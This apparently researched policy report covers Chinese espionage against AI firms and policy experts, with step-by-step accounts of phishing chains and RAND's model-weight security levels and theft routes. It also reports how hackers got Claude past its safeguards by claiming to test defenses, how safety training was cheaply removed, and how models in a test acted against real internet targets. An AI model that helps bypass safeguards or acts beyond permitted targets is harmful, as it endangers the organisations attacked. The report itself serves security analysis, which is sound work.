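In the best-known case of Chinese hacking involving an American AI company, the hackers used the company's model to attack other organizations rather than stealing from the company. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to be testing their targets' defenses. Claude did most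 of the work, and the hackers broke into a small number of the targets.

Anthropic didn't report that the group had stolen Claude's weights or any of the company's research. The hackers used the model much as a customer would, so Anthropic could watch them and close their accounts, which it couldn't have done if they had been running a stolen copy.

### The cases compared

| Case | Target | What the hackers or thief wanted | Result | Evidence of a link to the Chinese state |
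|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, early 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown | Stole details of its technology, but no models | None; OpenAI believed the hacker acted alone |
| SugarGh0st, May 2024 | Fewer than ten people tied to one AI organization, probably OpenAI | Probably unpublished information on generative AI | Failed, according to OpenAI | Weak: language and software, according to Proofpoint |
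| UNC6508, 2023–2025 | Medical research organizations | Defense, foreign policy, technology (including AI) and medicine | Copied emails for months | Moderate: Whitsell and colleagues say its priorities fit China's |
| CrowdStrike's count, 2025–2026 | Technology companies of all kinds | Varied; AI "likely" among them | No theft from an AI developer described | CrowdStrike attributes 58 percent of state-sponsored intrusions to China-linked groups |
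| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Google | Designs of chips and AI supercomputers | Took thousands of pages | A judge found it insufficient for an espionage conviction |
| Misuse of Claude, 2025 | Companies and governments, not Anthropic itself | Access to the targets' systems and data | Broke into a few | Strong, according to Anthropic |

The strongest evidence of a link to the Chinese state comes from a case in which nobody stole AI research. In the two cases where someone certainly took secrets from a frontier developer, there is either no evidence of such a link or the evidence failed in court. UNC6508 comes closest to showing both a state link and the theft of AI research, but its known victims don't build frontier models.

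### What is missing from the record

There seems to be no public report confirming that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The most serious recent accusation by American security agencies, made in September 2026, was about distillation (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Gladstone AI's claim that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights still rests on what unnamed employees suspect.

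Thieves have stolen less advanced models. SiliconANGLE reports that extortionists took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organization and threatened to publish both. According to CTech, Google's September report described state-aligned groups and criminals taking models, source code and research from healthcare, government and media organizations. CTech's summary doesn't separate what each group took, so it doesn't show that a state has stolen a model of any kind.

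No investigator has publicly traced a stolen method into a Chinese model, though it is rarely possible to tell from a finished model where its methods came from.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Google published its findings on UNC6508 about 33 months after the first known break-in. With the same delay, a theft in early 2024 would become public only in late 2026, when the stolen model would be long out of date. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach quiet for more than a year, until the press found out. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of model weights to the state only if it results in death or injury.

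Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If half of all such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of any public report should lower that estimate to 11 percent. If only one in ten would have, it should lower the estimate only to 18 percent. A theft from a closely watched American company might be more likely to leak than one from a hospital, but a victim can't leak news of a theft it never noticed.

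American intelligence agencies may be keeping some thefts secret, because announcing one can show the hackers how they were caught. But officials who want tougher security rules have reasons to publicize a clear case. American officials have named Ding, i-Soon and the companies they accuse of distillation, but they haven't publicly accused anyone of stealing a frontier model.

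## Why hackers go after AI policy experts, and what they could learn

The people TA419 tried to deceive in 2026 write about AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. They don't build AI or have model weights to steal, but a government that wants to know what Washington will do next could learn a lot from their email. There is no public evidence that TA419 got into any of their accounts. But hackers whom American officials tie to China have read the email of better-placed people, including the commerce secretary, whose department writes the chip export rules.

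### The TA419 emails

In February 2026, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). The military's use of Claude was highly controversial at the time, so an analyst could easily believe that Anthropic wanted an outside opinion.

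A larger campaign began on July 8. TA419 sent emails in the name of Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House science office, and later in the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy specialist. Some invited the recipient to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee." Others asked for help with a fictitious report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on AI export controls and supply chains.

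The opening emails contained no malicious links, so a spam filter had little to catch. The attack started only when someone answered:

1. TA419 sent a shortened link that supposedly led to more information.
2. The link went through a site that checked whether the visitor was human, behind a fake loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.
3. A second site showed a folder of documents. Clicking on one opened what looked like a new Chrome window with a Microsoft login form, but the window was only a picture drawn inside the page.
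4. The page passed the target's password and one-time code to Microsoft, which accepted them because they were genuine.
5. The page then captured the session cookie, a small piece of data that tells Microsoft a browser has already logged in. With it, the hackers could open the account themselves.

The page also ticked "Keep me signed in" for the victim, which makes a stolen session last longer, as Mascellino explains. One-time codes don't protect against this method, because the victim really is logging in. Passkeys, which Proofpoint recommends, do protect against it, because a browser will use a passkey only on the site it was created for, and the fake page is on a different site.

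Fewer than ten people at a handful of organizations received the emails. Proofpoint said this choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone" (quoted in *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*). The headline of Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, is misleading about these targets, who worked for universities, think tanks and law firms. Proofpoint didn't directly link TA419 to the Chinese government.

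Alex Engler, the only target Reuters identified, runs a center on media and technology at the University of Pennsylvania. The email invited him to join a new AI policy project. He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off," and that he discovered the deception by asking others in the field. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message. AI policy experts tend to know one another, so a familiar name can persuade them, but they can also easily check whether the message is real.

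The topics of the emails are weak evidence of what TA419 wanted, because a hacker will choose any topic that gets a reply. The choice of recipients is better evidence, though it also fits an interest broader than AI policy. TA419 already spied on people who work on defense, energy and foreign policy in the United States and Japan. It had registered web domains that resembled those of the Heritage Foundation, the World Economic Forum and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, according to Otto. AI policy looks like a recent addition to the subjects it targets.

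Even without a password, the hackers might have learned what a specialist thought about export controls from anyone who agreed to help with the fake Senate report and sent a few paragraphs.

### The fake sanctions bill

A year earlier, a different group, TA415, had used a similar trick during US-China trade talks. In July 2025 it posed as the US-China Business Council, a trade association, in emails inviting specialists to a closed-door briefing on Taiwan and China. A file for the supposed briefing carried the date August 11, the day before a tariff truce was due to expire.

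The emails sent in the name of Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, asked for comments on a draft law that would impose sanctions on China. The sender used free webmail accounts and put an imitation of the House's domain name before the @ sign.

TA415 wanted control of the target's computer, not just an email account. Proofpoint found that the link led to a password-protected archive containing a shortcut file. Opening the shortcut displayed a corrupt PDF while a script set up a remote tunnel, a feature of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code that lets programmers work on a distant computer. TA415 could then browse the target's files and run commands through Microsoft's software, which security programs are unlikely to block.

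Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that the emails went to US government agencies, business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. A letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quotes a finding by the security company Mandiant that the spyware would let hackers "burrow deep" into an organization if a recipient opened the file. No recipient has publicly admitted opening it.

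SecureWorld says the campaign was timed to the talks in Sweden that led to an extension of the truce. Proofpoint thinks TA415 probably wanted to know where economic relations were heading. That fits the evidence better than the House committee's claim, reported by LatestLY, that the campaign was meant to influence American policy and negotiating strategy. The committee's claim seems too strong, because reading someone's files doesn't influence policy by itself.

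The change of targets may be more revealing than the emails. In September 2024, TA415 had used nearly the same method against aerospace, chemical, insurance and manufacturing companies. Proofpoint considers such shifts a sign that a group's orders have changed. But TA415 is a contractor, so it may have found a different customer.

Hackers had targeted Moolenaar's committee before. Posing as a representative of ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned maker of port cranes, they sent phishing emails to four staff members who were confidentially investigating the company, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Is it my Congressman or the Chinese?*. The hackers presumably wanted to know what the committee had found.

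### A $10,000 consulting offer

Some spies offer to pay for information. In 2026 a staffer on the same committee received an email from someone claiming to work for Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting, a firm supposedly based in Hong Kong. The sender offered $10,000 for insights into American policy on China, trade and Venezuela.

The staffer told his supervisors, and the committee let him keep writing back to see how the operation worked. This account comes from the New York Times, as relayed in *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China.

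FDD's researchers found Nimbus Hub's website in November 2025. It shared servers and technical features with more than 100 suspicious domains, many of which seemed to belong to fake consulting and recruiting firms. In February 2026 OpenAI linked Nimbus Hub to people running operations tied to Chinese intelligence, who had used ChatGPT to write flattering, personalized messages. The approach to the staffer became public in May, after both reports. FDD concludes that exposing a front company isn't enough to stop it.

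The evidence of a Chinese state link is stronger here than for TA419, since FDD and OpenAI reached similar conclusions from different data. It still falls well short of proof in court. In the best-known case to reach a court, Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, pleaded guilty in 2020 to recruiting Americans for Chinese intelligence through a fake consultancy.

The $10,000 offer equals the lowest price that i-Soon, the Chinese hacking contractor, charged for breaking into an inbox. An inbox contains years of other people's messages, including any that a paid source might choose to leave out. But a source can explain what a message means and answer follow-up questions.

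### Email that hackers did read

The most important known breach of this kind took place in 2023, when a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key it had obtained to forge proof that it had already logged in. The law firm Paul Hastings cites the breach as an example of Chinese hackers reaching senior officials' email without phishing.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, published the details in 2024. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, in some cases for at least six weeks. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Their victims included Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing, and Don Bacon, a member of the House of Representatives.

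The hackers also read the email of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose inbox could have been one of the most useful sources on chip controls. Her department issued new restrictions on AI chips that October, four months after the State Department discovered the breach. The accounts were unclassified, and no public evidence shows that the hackers learned anything about the new rules.

Congressional staff may have suffered a similar breach more recently. The Financial Times reported in January 2026 that Chinese hackers had entered email systems used by staff of the House committees on China, foreign affairs, intelligence and the armed services. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the attack, and the Chinese embassy dismissed the report as speculation, so it is weaker evidence than the findings of the review board's official investigation.

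Hackers can also read Congress's email by breaking into the organizations it corresponds with. The Library of Congress, whose researchers write policy reports for lawmakers, said in 2024 that an intruder had read its messages with congressional offices from January to September that year. It blamed a foreign adversary but didn't say which.

### What an adviser's inbox contains

Officials often test ideas on outside experts, who gossip about what they hear. Think-tank specialists rarely have the final text of a rule, but their email could reveal that one is coming, roughly what it will cover and who is trying to stop it. Law firms may know more about the details, because companies ask them how to prepare.

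Experts on export controls also spend much of their time looking for gaps in the rules. They may send what they find to officials months before publishing it, or never publish it. A Chinese company could use these findings to decide what to buy and through whom. It would gain even more from knowing which gaps Washington planned to close.

Advance knowledge of an ownership rule could help a blacklisted company avoid it. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, and it suspended the change that November. A blacklisted company with 55 percent of a subsidiary could have kept the subsidiary outside the rule by selling a tenth of its stake, leaving it with 49.5 percent. With a few weeks' notice, it could have made the sale before anyone was watching for one.

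Knowing about disagreements in Washington is most useful during negotiations. The classic example is a naval conference in Washington in 1921, where Japan asked for seven tons of large warships for every ten that the United States had. American codebreakers read a telegram from Tokyo telling its delegates that they could accept six if they had to. The American delegates held out for six, and Japan gave in.

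A Chinese negotiator who knew which chip restrictions the White House was willing to trade away could offer less in return for them. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip. In July, after months of dispute among American officials and companies, it agreed to allow them. Email from people close to that dispute could have shown Beijing that support for the restriction was weak and that China needn't offer much to have it lifted.

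Hackers can also use a stolen account to deceive other people. Engler was suspicious of a message from someone claiming to be Parker, but he would have had much less reason to doubt a message from her real account that replied to an earlier conversation. Paul Hastings says North Korean hackers work this way, posing as reporters to steal experts' logins and then using those logins in wider spying. Even without a stolen account, hackers can reuse an identity that works. Citizen Lab found a China-linked group impersonating the same people to several targets.

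### What six weeks' warning is worth

Chinese companies have often stocked up on chips before American restrictions took effect. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new export controls, which came that October. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling advanced memory chips from Samsung, and Washington restricted sales of that memory in December.

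All of these companies could tell without espionage that restrictions were likely. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June 2023 that new chip limits were under consideration. But buyers usually did not know when the restrictions would come.

Nvidia's H20 chip shows how valuable it might have been to know the date of an export restriction in advance. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. On April 9, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell them to China. Nvidia announced this on April 15. According to Reuters, it hadn't warned some of its major Chinese customers, who were still expecting deliveries by the end of the year.

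Suppose one of those customers was receiving 2,000 H20s a week and learned of the restriction six weeks early. Without the warning, it would have received 12,000 chips before April 9. If it had responded by paying for faster delivery and doubled the rate, it would have received 24,000. At about $12,000 each, the extra 12,000 chips would have cost $144 million.

That is a useful amount of computing power, but not a huge one. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the speed of the H800, an older Nvidia chip that Washington restricted in 2023, so the extra chips would equal about 1,800 H800s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Judging by arithmetic speed alone, the forewarned company could train a model of that size every nine or ten weeks. It would more likely use the chips to answer customers' questions, which the H20 is much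 better suited to do.

China as a whole would gain less than the company if any of the extra 12,000 chips came out of other Chinese customers' orders. But Nvidia did have some chips to spare. It reported that the restriction kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. If the warning had brought all of those shipments forward, China would have received about 200,000 more chips, equal to roughly 31,000 H800s.

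| Who is warned | Extra H20s | Cost | Equivalent in H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company receiving 2,000 a week | 12,000 | $144 million | 1,800 |
| Every Chinese buyer, if Nvidia ships all it had ready | about 200,000 | $2.5 billion | about 31,000 |

The numbers in both rows are probably too high. If a company suddenly wants twice as many chips, its supplier will wonder why, and if a whole country does, it will make the news. The US government might then act sooner. An intelligence agency that passes on a warning also risks revealing which email account it is reading, so it might keep reading and not warn the companies.

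Reversals further reduce the value of advance warning about an export rule. Once Washington agreed in July to let H20 sales resume, chips stockpiled before the restriction had provided only a few months' head start. But a hacker who could also read about the debate over reversing the rule would know whether to stockpile at all.

### Ordinary spying with unusual effects

Many American intelligence officials would regard spying on policy advisers as normal. In 2015, after hackers took the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." He added that the United States would have done the same if it had the chance.

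The United States has done much the same in trade talks. In 1995 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Japanese officials during negotiations over car imports and passed what it learned to the American side. That is very close to what Proofpoint thinks TA415 was trying to do with its fake sanctions bill.

Other countries also spy on policy experts, and the methods are not specific to AI. Iranian hackers pose as journalists and scholars to question foreign policy specialists, according to Paul Hastings. Greig describes a separate China-linked campaign, reported by the security company Cisco Talos, that sent phishing emails to Taiwanese academics and think tanks in March 2026. The company found 16 affected or targeted organizations in eight Asian countries.

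The opposing argument is that this spying can make American policy fail, not just inform China about it. If China learns the date of a chip restriction in advance, it can buy more chips for its data centers before the restriction takes effect and keep using them afterward.

Both arguments are sound, since one is about whether the spying is legitimate and the other is about how much harm it does. The 2015 understanding between Obama and Xi doesn't forbid such spying, even if a ministry passes a stolen draft regulation to a company that profits from it.

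The harm is easy to exaggerate, however. In the H20 example, a secret warning could add $2.5 billion worth of chips by the most generous estimate, less than a sixth of what Chinese companies had ordered that quarter without any known help from spies. Buyers probably learn most of what they need to know from press reports, public hearings and the rules' own grace periods. When the Commerce Department cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories in May 2020, it allowed 120 days for orders already in production, and Huawei hurried to build up its stocks.

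The US government can make stolen information about upcoming export controls less valuable by putting the controls into effect sooner. The H20 restriction applied as soon as Nvidia was notified. The October 2023 rules were supposed to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the limits on its chips applied immediately.

When officials issue rules quickly, companies and allies get no chance to point out mistakes before the rules take effect. Moving quickly also doesn't protect lists of loopholes or negotiating positions from theft. Officials could protect those by consulting fewer outsiders, but then they would lose the advice of the people best at finding loopholes. Using passkeys and phoning the supposed sender have much smaller drawbacks, and either would probably have been enough to stop TA419's July emails.

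## Whether a state could steal a leading model's weights, and what it would gain

A state with first-rate hackers could probably steal the weights of a leading American model if it tried hard enough. The developers' defenses can stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency, and Anthropic has conceded that this is true of its own defenses. The state would get a working model that it could run without the developer's safeguards or supervision, but it would not learn how to build the next one.

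### RAND's five levels

The usual measure of how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which is based partly on interviews with 32 security and AI experts. The report sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop attacks of the first three classes.

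| Class of attack | Rough size of the operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
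| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

These budgets cover a single operation and leave out the tools and access that an agency already has.

China could mount attacks of the fourth and fifth classes. RAND thought that leading states could carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A developer at SL4 would therefore be fairly safe from China's routine hacking but not from an operation that Chinese leaders considered a top priority, and the best American model might well justify such an operation.

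RAND expected each of the first four security levels to stop the matching attacks in most cases. It said only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Thirty-eight ways in

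RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories:

| Category | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Using a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Using existing logins | 4 | Phishing; cracking passwords |
| Defeating the access system itself | 4 | Breaking its encryption; planting a backdoor |
| Going around the main defenses | 3 | Finding another, less secure copy |
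| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software; reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device; an armed break-in |
| Suppliers | 3 | Compromising equipment or code that the developer relies on |
| People | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a spy as a job candidate |

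Attackers have used most of these methods in the real world, though not necessarily against AI developers. Some are cheap, and RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states, so a company that has defended itself only against criminals may not have prepared for them.

A thief needs only one path that works. Excellent software security doesn't help against a bribed employee, and guards at one data center don't protect a second copy elsewhere. A state can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a failed one may alert the developer.

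The experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger. Developers now also have to worry about their own AI agents, because a hacker who tricks an agent with the right permissions has something close to an insider. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking test 122 times on several models, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that test caused more changes to Anthropic's August risk report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security.

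Two capable models had already leaked when RAND wrote. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models. Both developers had given the weights to outsiders, so these leaks are poor evidence of how hard it is to steal weights a developer hasn't shared.

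### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defense is to keep few copies of the weights and let few people access them. At SL3, a developer stores the weights in a few central locations, and at most 20 people can copy them. Other employees use the model through software that doesn't let them read the weights.

Copying the full weights also requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two. If 20 people can copy the weights and each has a 1 percent chance of working for a foreign intelligence service, the chance that at least one of them does is 18 percent. If every copy requires two people, the service must have at least two of the 20, and the chance falls to 1.7 percent. With 1,000 people, requiring two would hardly help, because at least two of them would almost certainly be spies.

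This calculation assumes that one spy doesn't recruit another and that the second person actually checks the request. A hacker who controls two employees' computers may not need a spy.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

### Limits on outgoing data

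Model weights are hard to steal partly because the file is so big. The time a thief needs to send it out is

$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

where $S$ is the size of the file and $r$ is the rate of transfer. One terabyte is eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, which is an ordinary office connection, it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabyte per second, it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

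A thief may not need the whole file. A model can work decently with each weight stored in only four bits, and part of a model might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful data is at most a tenth the size of the file, or 100 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
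| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers | 20 months | 2 months |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last two rows use figures that RAND offered as examples for SL3. The monthly allowance works well against one dishonest researcher, who would need more than eight years to take out 100 gigabytes, but poorly against hackers who have taken over all 50 accounts. RAND also wanted total output to stay below 1 percent of the weights a year, which 50 full allowances would far exceed.

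A bandwidth limit is useful only if the transfer takes longer than the developer needs to notice it. The hackers Google calls UNC6508 were inside a medical research university's network for 26 months. To stop intruders from taking a terabyte in that time, the limit would have to be below about 15 kilobytes per second, and to stop them from taking 100 gigabytes, below about 1.5. The one-megabyte limit is hundreds of times higher than the second figure.

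Limits on outgoing data are harder to apply to the servers that answer customers. If a developer sends out a trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, at four bytes each, that is four terabytes a day, or four times the size of a one-terabyte model. Split evenly among 10,000 servers, that is 400 megabytes each. A hacker who controlled one server and replaced all its answers with pieces of the weights would need almost seven years to get the whole model out. With 1,000 servers, it would take two and a half days, but many customers would notice that they weren't getting answers.

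RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them very effective and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work. The limits also don't stop someone who physically carries the file out. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which is why RAND's higher security levels ban personal devices near the weights.

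### Protected hardware

A hacker who takes over a server can switch off any limit its software enforces. At SL4, a developer has to build such limits into hardware, where an intruder can't change them remotely.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing. Developers can encrypt weights in storage but normally have to decrypt them to run the model, which leaves them readable in the computer's memory. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in 2024 RAND didn't consider the technology ready for everyday use.

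### The December 2026 reviews

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

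Anthropic disputed the reviews, telling the Financial Times that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can't easily check how many copies of the weights exist or whether a transfer limit works. Better information could have raised or lowered the rating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes letting independent auditors see confidential information and publish their conclusions about developers' safety and security claims.

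The rating also describes each company as a whole, not its individual models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). A developer might guard its newest model better than its older ones.

Anthropic's own risk report from August is better evidence than the anonymous ratings. In it, the company described its security as inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It treated sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other frontier developer met the necessary standard either. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so their exclusion is consistent with a rating just below that level.

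The ratings did not surprise people who follow the subject. In June, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

Recent break-ins suggest that some non-state attackers can get past AI companies' defenses. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security company, got into OpenAI with the help of Claude. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had used a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, that route gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip and closed it within a day. The contractors could use the model but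 didn't have its weights.

The Hacktron case also raises doubts about RAND's classes, which date from before AI could do much of a hacker's work. If three people with a good model can do what once took ten, SL3 may no longer stop all the criminals it was meant to.

Both companies have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to better counter foreign spies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, November 2026). RAND recommended hiring people with this kind of experience for SL4, because states use methods that other attackers don't have.

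### What the developers have promised

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which say what protections a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those of 12 companies. Their promises on weight security differ a good deal:

- Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Anthropic designed the security half of it to protect weights from attackers other than states, using limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.
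- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires adequate security before the company releases a model with "High" capability. For the next step, "Critical," it calls for a halt to development until the company has worked out a sufficient standard.
- Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly. It recommended about SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.
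- Meta's 2025 framework promised protection against theft of the most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's aimed to stop motivated attackers other than states.

Future AGI, a company that sells tools for testing AI, describes Anthropic's policy as the most prescriptive of the three biggest developers' policies, though that doesn't necessarily make it the most demanding. Only Google's framework names a security level that RAND designed to stop states, and it recommends that level, rather than requiring it, for models with a particular ability. None of these documents sets a date for keeping out Chinese intelligence.

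The frameworks also depend on the developer's own judgment of how dangerous its model is. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to conclude that the model isn't yet dangerous enough to require expensive security.

### What a thief gets

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer monitoring its use. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also notes that a thief could run it without some of its safety mechanisms. Some of these are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and the thief would leave them out.

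Other safeguards come from the model's training, but further training can undo them cheaply. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

With the weights, a Chinese developer could also train the model further for military work, or use the model's answers to train one of its own. It could collect as many answers as its chips allowed, along with the reasoning that American companies hide from customers.

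A stolen copy would also help hackers attack the original. With the weights, they could calculate, rather than guess, which inputs make the model misbehave, and use those inputs against American companies and agencies that rely on the same model.

The model's discoveries could also be valuable. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency warned that unpublished findings by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A thief who missed the researchers' notes might be able to use a stolen model to reproduce the discoveries, but this would be slow and uncertain. According to ynet, American authorities said the threat to encryption was neither immediate nor widespread.

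A state that stole the weights would not get the team that made the model, the training data or the chips to run it, so a single theft would probably close the American lead only for a while. It might not get the architecture either, which is the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought a thief could perhaps work that out from the weights.

The weights also don't reveal most of the methods behind them, which are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such methods and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting them. The methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A developer could fully secure its weights and still lose the knowledge that would help China for longest. RAND thinks, though, that most frontier developers may already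 take many of the measures at the lower levels of the new scale.

### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

There seems to be no good public estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost a whole company. Data centers are probably the largest expense. American operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centers, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If better security added 5 percent to $300 billion of annual spending, it would cost $15 billion a year. The real figure could be much lower, because only the buildings that hold the best weights need this protection.

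IAPS argues that security is cheaper when builders include it from the start, and that some features can't be added later. The data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Many will also be outside the West, where IAPS expects them to be especially vulnerable.

The loss of research speed may matter more to the companies. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity much more than SL3. SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving customers, and engineers can't plug in a laptop to diagnose a fault.

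Better security could also slow safety research. Many researchers who study how models work use software that gives them the full weights, and RAND noted that such access fails to meet even SL3. Those researchers would have to rebuild their tools or work in an isolated room.

Training across several sites could become impossible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit writing a standard for the highest level of security, doesn't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state. If not, developers would have to carry data between sites on disks, according to its *Open Questions*. If two data centers training one model needed to exchange updates every minute, a courier who took two hours would make each exchange 120 times slower.

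The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used in office networks may not cope with the amount of data that moves through an AI data center. Responding to a suspected break-in is also expensive. If a developer had to stop 100,000 chips for a day, and an hour on each was worth $2, a false alarm would cost $4.8 million. Whoever decides whether to stop them might well wait for more evidence.

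### How soon it could happen

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 controls and aims for security against the most capable states, known as Security Level 5 (SL5), by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare, and it is meant to let developers switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. More than 50 people have taken part in the task force's work, including decision-makers from AI companies and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

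This approach is sensible because a company could keep working quickly until it had a model worth protecting. But the decision would have to come six months before the model needed protection. Six months is most of the American lead, and a Chinese spy who learned of the decision would know how long was left to steal the weights.

Data centers designed only to run finished models may solve part of the problem sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes such buildings, with links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND says developers can build them now with proven technology. This is more optimistic than its 2024 judgment about SL5, but the two are compatible because running a finished model requires much less access to the weights than research does. RAND recommends these centers for national security and emergency response, not for everything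 a developer does, so a thief could still target copies used for research.

### Who should pay

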